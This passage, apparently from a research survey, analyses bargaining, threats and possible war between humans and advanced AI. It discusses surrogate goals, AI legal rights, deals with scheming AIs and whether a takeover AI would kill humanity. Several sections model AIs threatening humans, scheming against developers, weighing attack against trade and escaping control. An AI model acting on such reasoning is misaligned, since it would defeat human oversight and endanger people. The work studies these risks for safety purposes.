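If everyone could make and verify any promise, many wars would have no cause, but a small improvement in the ability to make commitments wouldn't necessarily make war less likely. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage agents to make threats more often, and he says some unpublished modeling by his organization, the Center on Long-Term Risk, supports this.

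Bargaining can fail in a simple invented case where an AI demands 10 units from humans and threatens to destroy something worth 20 to them if they refuse. The AI would lose 15 by carrying out the threat. It tries to bind itself to do so, but this works only some of the time, and when it fails, the AI backs down and loses nothing. Most human leaders give in when they would lose less on average than by refusing, but a fifth never give in, and the AI can't tell which ones.

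If the AI's commitment method works 40% of the time, humans who refuse lose 8 units on average, so nobody gives in and the AI has no reason to make the threat. If the method works 60% of the time, they lose 12 on average, so four-fifths of leaders give in. The AI now expects to gain 6.2 units by threatening, but it also carries out the threat 12% of the time, so the more reliable method creates a risk of destruction that the less reliable one did not.

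If the stubborn leaders could prove they would never give in, the AI would have no reason to threaten them. The destruction would stop, but the other leaders would still have to meet the AI's demands.

### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Since some bargaining may fail whatever anyone does, several researchers have looked for ways to make failure less destructive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent runs his business. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could instruct his agent to take a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money as seriously as the threat to buy the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the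 agent refused and she carried out the threat, Bob would lose nothing.

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that draws threats away from what an agent's owner really cares about. For example, Bob might make his agent care about preventing money from being burned, so that Alice threatens to burn money instead of harming something Bob values. This works only if Alice believes that the agent cares about the surrogate goal as much as the original. She also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

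Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals on language-model agents in 101 scenarios. Simply telling a model to adopt a surrogate goal worked much less well than fine-tuning it or using a three-step procedure, in which the model detects the surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds without seeing the original. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, so they show that people can build simple versions of surrogate goals, but not that a superintelligence would find them convincing.

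One-sided transparency could help. If humans appointed an AI to bargain for them, a superintelligence might be able to read that AI and confirm that its surrogate goal was real. Humans would still have to trust their negotiator, and the superintelligence would have to want to avoid needless harm or save resources.

Surrogate goals are closely related to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division or on who would have won. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. The players agree in advance to choose symbolic moves, called tokens, which determine their real actions and any payments between them.

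| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. A player who expected to win by daring can still expect to, and neither player loses from the change. When both dare, the agreement replaces a certain crash with a lottery between crashing and both swerving. The other improvements come from an extra move in the original game that produces 8 units for Player 1 and none for Player 2. Player 2 would never normally choose this move, because swerving is always better for that player, but in the token game the players can commit to using it and share the 8 units.

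Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the tokens. They find that, with this addition, safe Pareto improvements exist in essentially every game that isn't constant-sum. So even when rivals can't agree on how they would have divided their gains, they can often find an arrangement that benefits both. But the players must be able to make binding joint commitments, and a superintelligence that controlled nearly everything might have no suitable outside party to trade with.

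Agents may not use a better arrangement even when one is available. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs would probably adopt safe Pareto improvements by default, but that they could fail to if they preferred different improvements or demanded more because conflict had become less harmful. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, an AI that needs human approval to change its values couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change.

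A more basic limit for humans facing a superintelligence is that the main proposals deliberately preserve each side's bargaining power. They could therefore make war or a failed threat less destructive without giving humans a larger share.

### Preferences that favor conflict

All the remedies so far assume that each side would rather avoid the losses from fighting. A spiteful agent counts its opponent's losses as gains, so war harms it less and may even benefit it. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but weaker forms would still shrink the range of deals an agent would accept. A taste for risk, or a wish to punish anyone who refused the agent's preferred settlement, would also shrink that range.

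Even slight spite matters a great deal when the capability gap is wide. In the previous section's wide-gap example, the AI lost 0.001 of the prize by fighting and humans lost 0.1. If the AI valued each unit of human loss at a hundredth of a unit of its own gain, the value it placed on human losses would fully offset its own loss from fighting. If it valued each unit of human loss at more than about 12% of a unit of its own gain, it would prefer war even to receiving the whole prize without a fight.

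Greater intelligence would not fix this, because a spiteful AI would use its current preferences to decide whether to change them, and so would have little reason to remove its spite. Developers would probably have to prevent spite during training. Clifton points out that selecting AIs for doing better than their opponents, instead of for doing well in absolute terms, could reward them for harming others even when this also harms them. He suggests identifying and removing training environments that do this, as long as removing them doesn't make the AIs less competitive.

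## Contracts and property rights between humans and AIs

People who don't trust each other can still trade if a court will make both of them keep their word. Salib and Goldstein propose extending this arrangement to AIs by giving them the legal right to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them or damages what they own. Corporations already have these rights, although they aren't human and often want different things from the people they deal with. The proposal is meant to give both humans and AIs with goals of their own more to gain from peace than from war. It doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

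### Why both sides would attack

Under present law, an AI is property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals can delete or retrain it, and the police and courts will take the company's side. An AI that expects this has reason to act first, which gives humans reason to shut it down sooner. The company gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, while the rest of humanity shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

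Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack here is anything meant to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so deleting or retraining the AI counts as one. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked.

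Threatening to punish AIs that harm people would not deter an AI that expects humans to delete it, because it has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. Suppose the law makes humans treat an obedient AI well enough that it gets a payoff of 1,500, while humans get 3,500 from its work. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer using the AI to leaving it alone.

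But this works only for some starting payoffs. If the payoff from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than the 1,000 it gets by fighting and still keep more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep honoring a right that requires them to give something up every day.

### Many small contracts instead of one treaty

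Salib and Goldstein argue that no court could enforce the most obvious contract between humans and AIs, a treaty in which each side promises not to attack the other. If an AI broke the treaty and won, there would be no working courts left, and perhaps no humans left to bring a case.

A court can enforce smaller bargains. Suppose an AI agrees to design a vaccine in return for computing time. If both sides keep the bargain, each gets 3. Without a contract, a side that cheats gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both expect to be cheated, so they don't trade, and each gets 1. With a contract, a court makes the cheater pay what it owes plus the costs of the case. Cheating then brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

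Each round of trade earns each side 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that peace has become the better choice.

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

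The contracts don't forbid war. They give each side an income that it would lose by starting one.

### How patient the two sides must be

The figure of 1,667 rounds assumes that a gain in the distant future is worth as much as a gain today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only for very patient traders. If each round is worth δ times the one before, an endless series of rounds is worth

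3 ÷ (1 − δ)

Endless trade is worth more than 5,000 only if δ is above 99.94%. At 99.95%, the footnote is right, and trade overtakes attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. At 99.9%, endless trade is worth only 3,000, so trade never overtakes attack.

This requirement is harder to meet when rounds last longer. If the two sides trade once a week, valuing each round's gains at 99.94% of the previous round's means valuing next year's gains at about 97% of this year's, which a patient AI might well do. If they trade once a year, the AI can discount the future by no more than 0.06% a year.

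The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each round that humans will repeal the AI's rights or run out of things to sell. Trade is then worth about 3,000 on average, even to an AI that doesn't discount the future.

The model also assumes that a side that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned. After 2,000 rounds of trade, an AI would have earned 6,000, and attacking would reduce its total to 5,000. A real AI would keep what it had already achieved, such as the prime numbers it had found, and might also be able to seize what humans had saved from their own 6,000. If humans had saved all 6,000 and the AI could take it, an attack would bring the AI another 11,000, and trade would be better only if δ were above about 99.97%. Humans who had spent their gains on better health would have less for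 an AI to take.

This assumption matters even more in the shorter, three-round game that Salib and Goldstein solve in their appendix. Each side earns 4 a round from trade, or 12 over the whole game, while a side that makes a successful surprise attack ends up with 10 in total. But if the players kept their earlier gains, a side that traded twice and then attacked would finish with 18. Each side would expect the other to attack in the last round, so it would attack in the second, and by the same reasoning in the first. Trade could then last only if neither side knew which round would be the last, as Salib and Goldstein assume in their main model.

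### Trust and the role of law

Even if both sides are patient enough, war remains possible. If the AI expects humans to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, and the same is true for humans. Mutual attack and mutual trade are therefore both Nash equilibria. Salib and Goldstein describe the game as a stag hunt, in which each player wants to cooperate only if the other will.

How much trust the players need depends on how much trade is worth. If V is the total value of trade to one side, it should trade only if it puts the chance that the other side will also trade above

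1,000 ÷ (V − 4,000)

| Rounds of trade, without discounting | Value of trade to each side | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

Salib and Goldstein argue that trade is worth so much more than conflict that rational players would choose it. But when players expect just enough rounds for trade to beat attack, each side must be almost certain that the other will trade. If each side thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack, trade is the rational choice only when they expect more than 2,000 rounds.

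Salib and Goldstein propose law as a focal point for when humans and AIs doubt whether they can trust each other. If a public law gave AIs the right to trade, both sides would know what to expect, much as drivers know from traffic law which side of the road to use. They recommend granting these rights early, before AIs are dangerous. Humans could exploit weak AIs, so choosing to pay them instead would be a sacrifice that showed humans were serious.

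Salib and Goldstein doubt that humans and AIs would start trading without new laws, however much both sides stood to gain, because judges follow the law as written and AI companies are unlikely to give outdated systems their own bank accounts. This is a good reason to change the law in advance, but it also shows a weakness in treating humanity as one player. A single company could break the peace by deleting an AI, even if most people wanted to trade with it.

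Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw AIs' contract and property rights if AIs did something frightening, such as trying and failing to take over. That makes granting the rights less risky for humans. But an AI can foresee this, and may worry about losing its property because of what another AI does. AIs would have more reason to trust the law if it let humans withdraw these rights only from AIs that had committed an offense.

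### When the capability gap widens

In the model, humans and AIs have the same payoffs. For a superintelligence, an attack would probably be less risky and destroy less, so the return from attacking could rise toward 6,000, the highest combined payoff in the first table. The superintelligence's gain from trade could also fall. In the earlier example of Freedonia and Sylvania, when Freedonia became a thousand times faster, its gain from the same trade fell by a factor of a thousand.

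| AI's return from attack | AI's gain per round of trade | Rounds before trade overtakes attack, without discounting | Lowest δ at which endless trade beats attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 | 1,667 | 99.94% |
| 6,000 | 3 | About 2,000 | 99.95% |
| 6,000 | 0.003 | About 2 million | 99.99995% |

At one round a week, two million rounds would take about 38,000 years. The fall in the gain from trade matters far more here than the rise in the return from attack, and it also changes what humans should do. If they know that the AI will find attack more profitable, they can't rely on it to trade, however much they would gain from trading.

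Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep trade with humans more valuable to an AI than seizing their property, but that depends on whether human labor keeps its value. They concede that if humans have nothing left to offer, the AI will do best by taking their property. They think that granting or withholding rights will make no difference if an AI is already strong enough to overpower humanity reliably.

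### Whether rights would help AIs gather power

One objection to letting AIs own property is that they might use their earnings to buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights wouldn't make much difference to an AI that humans could easily control. They argue that the danger comes from moderately powerful AIs, which in their model attack anyway if they have no rights, so granting rights would at worst postpone the war. Salib and Goldstein accept that a later war could be worse if the AI had used the delay to become so strong that it no longer feared humans or gained from trading with them.

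The reply depends on how likely war is without rights. Suppose war is certain and humans have an even chance of losing it. Rights are then worth granting even if they lead to a 30% chance of eventual defeat. But if humans can usually keep the AI under control, and the chance of war is only 40%, their chance of defeat without rights is 20%, so the same rights would make them less safe. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve, and they note that other games could describe the starting position. The risk of making AIs richer may be harder to justify in those games.

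Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could stop AIs from improving themselves without human oversight or from investing in weapons and political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves freely, because AIs could soon far outnumber people, and an AI that coordinated with many copies of itself might no longer have reason to keep the peace. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which would make it harder for humans to judge how strong AIs are.

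Salib and Goldstein (2024) explain in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* that rights make an AI's duties enforceable, since an AI with property has something to lose. In a later article, they propose basing penalties on how much an offense helped the AI escape control, because such an offense might do no immediate harm. But fines can deter only an AI that humans can catch and force to pay. An AI that succeeded in secretly improving itself might be able to avoid any fine.

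Humans could also try to keep war damaging to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over. Losing those chips might hurt an AI far more than it would hurt people, who do most of their computing on simpler hardware. Such a system would have to survive an AI's attempts to disable it before attacking.

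A separate worry is that AIs would end up with much of the world's wealth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that humans could still be better off, because AIs that kept some of their earnings would work harder and invent more. If an economy grew by 7% a year with AI rights and 5% without them, and AIs with rights consumed half of the output, the half left for humans would exceed the whole output of the economy without AI rights after 37 years.

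This assumes that AIs don't increase their share in the meantime, and that they would respond to pay as human workers do. Developers might be able to train AIs to work hard without pay. *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* proposes taxing and redistributing large fortunes owned by humans or AIs. That could keep AIs' share from growing, but only while the government was strong enough to collect the tax.

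### Deals with early AIs

An AI can't make an enforceable contract today. A customer can refuse to pay it, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Some researchers still want developers to offer AIs deals, to discover dangerous goals before AIs become too strong to control.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, is about AIs that secretly work against their developers but are not yet strong enough to take over. In its hypothetical scenario, set in March 2028, a company has automated software engineering with AIs that are each about ten times as productive as the people they replaced. The company's safety team can't tell whether the AI is scheming. The company could offer to pay the AI to reveal its real goals and help guard against more dangerous AIs later.

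In *Linkpost*, Buck (2025) expects that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse a deal with humans. A weaker scheming AI might accept because it had no better option.

How much an AI would demand in a deal depends on its chance of taking over and on how far it trusts the developer. Suppose the AI values every unit of resources equally. It has a 1% chance of taking everything and gets nothing if it fails, and accepting the deal means giving up that chance. If it were certain that the developer would keep its promise, it would want more than 1% of everything. If it thought there was only a 10% chance of that, it would want more than 10%. With a 20% chance of taking over and the same lack of trust, even a promise of everything would not be enough.

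AIs that get diminishing returns from resources would accept far less than AIs that don't. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Making deals with early schemers* thinks buying off such AIs would take a very small fraction of future resources, and that developers would waste a great opportunity by not making credible offers.

The same arithmetic shows why believable human promises could save so much. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, which builds on the Redwood proposal and on Lukas Finnveden's notes about cooperating with unaligned AIs, suggests largely avoiding the problem by favoring deals that both sides can complete soon and verify over deals that depend on long-term human promises. For example, a developer could provide computing time today in return for information it could check today. This is sensible, but it may not satisfy an AI whose goals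 depend on what happens centuries from now.

For a longer deal, the developer could put money in a trust and give human trustees a legal duty to spend it on something the AI had asked for. The agreement would then be between humans, so courts could enforce it under existing law. The developer could also build a record of paying smaller debts. It would need to mark genuine offers in a way it never used in tests, because an AI that had seen many invented offers would have little reason to believe a real one.

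The AI might also be afraid to consider an offer, since doing so could reveal that it had something to confess. Another suggestion in the comments on *Making deals with early schemers* is to let the AI think the offer over in a demonstrably private scratchpad, where it can reason before answering. This would make it harder for the developer to watch for scheming.

Humans would also have to check that the AI kept its side of the bargain. If a company paid for confessions, a harmless AI might invent one. The company would avoid much of this problem by paying for something engineers could test, such as revealing a flaw the AI had hidden in their code.

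### Whether AIs would share their law with humans

Once AIs are strong enough to ignore human courts, humans can rely on property law only if AIs want to uphold it. The economist Robin Hanson thinks they might, because they would need law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he argues that in the long run it matters more for humans and robots to share an acceptable law than to agree on the right values.

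Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes Hanson's comparison of living alongside AIs to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the local people to respect their property. Hanson expects that in a vast and rich economy, humans' savings would buy them a comfortable life, even if they no longer had much influence. His argument requires less of humans than Salib and Goldstein's does, because people would not have to remain useful. They would only have to own something and share a legal system with AIs that wanted to preserve it.

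A commenter on Hanson's post asks why developers who could make robots obey the law would not give them other good values as well. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* similarly argues that having the whole world economy want to please you would be far better than just being able to trade with it. Both replies are persuasive if developers can choose an AI's values. Hanson's argument is more useful if they can't, because an AI that didn't care about people could still want a law that protected its property.

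Superintelligences might need law less than people do. According to the abstract of *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, a 2024 University of Oxford lecture on AI and law, general rules help people because they have limited memories, show favoritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. Superintelligences might settle each dispute separately or inspect one another's code, which might leave no general law for humans to share.

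Even AIs that needed law could respect one another's property and still take what humans owned. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* begins by comparing trade with seizure, which suggests that the strong would take humans' property whenever they gained more from theft than from trade. Its author had doubted Hanson's argument for this reason but later came to partly agree with him.

That comparison omits the damage that theft might do to the law. Suppose 100 AIs hold 1,000 units each, while all humans together hold 1,000. If the AIs divided humans' property equally, each would gain 10. If their own legal system then broke down, each would lose about 500. They would do better to leave humans' property alone if taking it raised the chance of a breakdown by more than 2 percentage points. If the AIs' wealth grew a thousandfold and humans' did not, the threshold would fall to 0.002 percentage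 points.

Shared law therefore protects humans best when they own only a small part of the total, and would protect them little early on, when they owned almost everything. If the 100 AIs held 10 units each and humans held 99,000, each AI would risk its 10 units to gain 990 by taking an equal share of humans' property.

The weakness in Hanson's argument is that the AIs might see no danger to themselves in robbing humans. If they all understood that the law protected every AI and no human, taking humans' property would set no precedent for taking an AI's. The AIs could make this division more secure through binding agreements with one another.

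An agreement among AIs to deny rights only to humans would be less secure if the AIs varied widely in strength. The weakest AIs might defend humans' rights for fear of losing their own next, and AIs that expected newer models to overtake them would have a similar reason to protect the weak. But if even the weakest AI was far stronger than any human, the AIs might easily agree to exclude only humans.

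In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots live among each other and use the same institutions, so that many alliances include both and it is harder to divide humans from robots. If AIs had lent money to people and owned companies jointly with them, taking human property would harm some AIs too.

Salib and Goldstein mention a historical case that shows the strength and limits of this idea. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it accused, many of them from Jewish families that had converted to Christianity. Foreign merchants could not recover loans to anyone it imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant. The whole country lost trade, but the king and nobility could do little to stop the seizures.

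Hanson's argument also depends on there being several AIs that can threaten one another. Foresight Institute argues that a small participant has an interest in upholding a system of voluntary cooperation because it needs others' help to reach its goals. If one participant becomes almost as large as all the others combined, that interest can disappear. A single superintelligence with no rivals would not need property law to keep the peace with equals.

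## Harm from indifference, and reasons to spare the weaker party

A superintelligence with no rivals could destroy humanity without disputing who owned what. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Even an AI that was not hostile could cause this harm if it had no reason, however small, to avoid it.

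### Death as a side effect

People need farmland, energy and a climate they can survive in, and an AI's industry could take away any of these. Heat is the least obvious danger. Nearly all the energy machines use becomes heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much from the Sun. If an AI built fusion reactors across the planet, Earth would warm until it radiated the extra heat away.

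| Energy industry adds on Earth, compared with human use today | Share of absorbed sunlight | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 1% | 0.7 °C |
| 1,000 times | 17% | 11 °C |
| 6,000 times | 100% | 55 °C |

These rough figures assume that radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. They leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, which would add to the warming. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would go from today's level to the bottom row in under 13 years.

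The middle row complicates Drexler's argument about growth. A thousandfold expansion may weaken the motive to fight, but it could make much of Earth uninhabitable if energy use there grew with it. Solar panels on the ground would add less heat, because Earth already absorbs most of that light, but they would take up land. Moving industry into space would avoid both problems if the AI did so early enough.

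Soares describes two other dangers in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An AI might burn living things as fuel, to speed up its research or launch its space probes sooner. It might also freeze Earth by surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. He points out that an indifferent AI would take both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to harvest. Commenting on the post, Christiano argues that climate damage from rapid industrialization is a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere. The heat figures support him, since industry could make Earth unlivable while using a tiny fraction of the Sun's output.

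### The light that reaches Earth

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, has argued in talks and interviews that advanced AIs would mostly leave people alone. Space is hostile to humans but suits robots, and it holds far more energy and material than the thin layer of Earth where life exists. He also expects AIs to be most interested in other AIs, because beings tend to compete and cooperate with those whose goals resemble their own. Some AIs might study humans out of curiosity about where AIs came from.

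He is right that most of the resources are beyond Earth. But AIs that paid attention only to one another could still ruin Earth by fighting, even if none of them wanted the planet.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers a similar argument from people who want to accelerate AI. He calculates what it would cost an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disk of radius R at a distance d, so the fraction of the light it intercepts is

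πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but his wealth gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't care about. Likewise, an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would do slightly worse by leaving a hole in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth.

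Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, it would not need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, which is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing food would take more, because plants waste most of the light they receive. If crops turned 0.5% of that light into food, feeding everyone would take about a thousandth of Earth's sunlight.

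The peace condition shows how little concern an AI would need. Suppose it is certain to win, has nothing to gain from trade, and values every unit of energy equally. If the Sun's whole output is worth 1 to it, taking everything is worth 1, and leaving Earth its light is worth 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ + v, where v is the value it puts on human survival. It therefore spares Earth whenever

v > 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI with no concern at all takes the light, and an AI with almost any concern leaves it.

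Schmidhuber's point about the size of space matters for an AI whose generosity grows with its wealth. Such an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to weaker beings. That share would provide about a 450th of the sunlight Earth receives if the AI had one star, and more than twice what Earth receives if it had a thousand. Another AI might value human survival only a tenth as much as what it could do with Earth's sunlight. If its utility is linear in resources, it would take the light however many stars it owned.

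Some AIs might want only a few gigawatts of power and stop there. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build another. An unambitious AI might also build an ambitious one to do its work. Humans would need every sufficiently powerful AI to show restraint, or the restrained ones to stop the rest.

### Costs that the sunlight figure leaves out

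Sunlight is a small part of what an AI might give up by sparing humans. Early on, Earth would be the AI's only industrial base, and protecting people would slow its expansion. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A patient AI would lose very little from such a delay. If the matter it could ever reach dwindles over about ten billion years, a month's delay would put roughly one part in 120 billion of it out of reach.

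An AI that was impatient, had competitors or feared humans could lose far more.

| What sparing people involves | Share of its prospects the AI gives up |
|---|---|
| Leaving Earth its sunlight, if the AI has one star | 1 part in 2.2 billion |
| Expanding a month later, without discounting | 1 part in 120 billion |
| Expanding a month later, discounting by 5% a year | 1 part in 250 |
| Expanding a month later than an equal rival, if both double every month | 1 part in 3 |
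| Accepting a one-in-a-million chance that humans build a rival that takes half | 1 part in 2 million |

In the fourth row, the AI that waits is half the size of its rival when it starts growing, so it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. A few days' delay would hardly reduce what AIs as a group could obtain, but one of them could lose a large share. If both AIs agreed to wait, neither would lose ground, so people's lives might depend on the AIs avoiding the bargaining failures described earlier. Rivals can discourage an attack on humans, but they can also leave an AI unable to protect them without losing too much. Soares is less worried about long struggles over resources, because he thinks one AI could gain a decisive lead quickly.

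The last row concerns human interference. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, and Soares argues that killing them would be easier than guarding against this. Shulman replies that several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need. His reply is persuasive for an AI that already controls the planet. An AI still fighting for control could not spare guards so easily, and Christiano thinks a weak AI is especially likely to find killing people useful.

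### Whether an AI would care slightly

Soares accepts that an AI would spare humans if it enjoyed having them around. But he thinks that making it care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasted as it became more capable and reflected more, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

Christiano thinks the amounts involved are too small for such confidence. He guesses an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at around 50%. Shulman agrees with almost all of this, and adds that an AI might also keep people alive for trade or scientific study.

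Their argument continues under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. There Christiano uses "kindness" to mean giving some resources to weak beings that already exist, so that they get what they want. He estimates that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, would devote more than a millionth of their resources to kindness. He argues that it would be strange to feel sure that AIs would devote less than a trillionth.

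Yudkowsky has responded to such arguments by listing accidents that may have made humans kind, such as their need to trade favors and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks a long list weakens the case that kindness is rare, because other minds could become kind through some of the same causes or through different ones. Developers train AIs to imitate people and reward them for appearing kind, which might produce some real kindness.

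An AI with many different preferences is also more likely to have one that is kind in this sense. If it had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.1% chance of being kind, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. But the same arithmetic applies to cruelty. A commenter asks why an AI with a trillionth of its preferences devoted to protecting weak beings could not have another trillionth devoted to watching its enemies suffer. Christiano considers such preferences entirely plausible, and objects only to the prediction that AIs would kill people out of indifference. Even if he is right, an AI that cares about humans in the wrong way could still harm them.

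Soares's best reply is that an AI might find a better use for the resources it would otherwise spend on humans out of kindness. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could turn fish into beings that understood friendship. Oliver Habryka, another participant in the exchange, expects an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI reflects on it, so the AI might come to prefer an idealized human to the people who exist. Another commenter replies that an AI with some kindness would steer its own development to preserve that kindness. Habryka answers that the process might seem fine to the AI and still horrify us.

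An AI that cares about people only as a type, and not about particular people, could have reason to replace the ones who exist. Suppose it values any human-like being and can design one that gives it twice as much value per watt as an existing person. It would then gain by replacing everyone on Earth, even if it had already filled other planets with its designs. If it cared about the particular people already alive, replacing them would destroy what it valued.

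Christiano's argument makes it hard to defend near-certainty that an AI would have no concern at all. It is weaker evidence that any concern would be for existing people and what they want. During the exchange, Soares moved a little toward thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people alive but warp them.

### Survival in a form people would not choose

Christiano thinks ordinary kindness would rule out the worst of this, because someone trying to help another creature would notice that it didn't want the help. Soares worries about changes that people accept one at a time. He compares humans to teenagers who might permanently commit to foolish philosophies if they had the power. A person could consent to each step and still end up with a life they would have rejected at the start.

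An AI that cares very slightly about humans may also keep them alive only in the form that takes the fewest resources. Redwood Research guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while industry destroyed the oceans would take less, and keeping them only as uploads, which are digital copies of their brains, might take about a trillionth. Suppose preserving Earth would take half a billionth, and an AI would use at most a tenth of a billionth to keep humans alive in any form. It would not preserve Earth, but it would scan everyone's brain. Redwood Research counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection.

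Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of that 25%, the takeover itself for about 5, and an active desire to harm people for about 4. It describes the estimates as low-effort and very speculative.

The largest source of uncertainty is the AI's motive. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive at perhaps 85%, while a commenter on its article puts it at no more than 10% to 15%. To show how limited such a motive might be, the commenter describes an AI that counts each killing as a loss of 1, a star under its own control as worth 1,000, and a star under human control as worth 10. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it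 would not give those people one star to use as they liked.

### Hume and Gauthier on unequal power

Even if a stronger party felt no kindness toward humans, they might hope that morality or self-interest would restrain it. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. He concluded that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could own nothing except by our permission.

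Hume thought that rules of justice exist because they are useful to people of roughly equal strength. Each person respects others' property partly because others respect theirs. The powerful gain nothing from extending these rules to creatures that can't resist, so only compassion protects the weak. Hume could assume that the powerful felt compassion, since he was writing about humans. But he knew that even human compassion could fail, because he wrote that Europeans who believed themselves far superior to Native Americans had abandoned both justice and humanity in dealing with them.

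The philosopher David Gauthier tried to build morality without relying on compassion. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that self-interested agents do better if they become "constrained maximizers", who keep fair agreements with others of the same kind even when they could gain by cheating. Agents can partly see each other's dispositions, so they cooperate with those who are trustworthy and avoid the rest.

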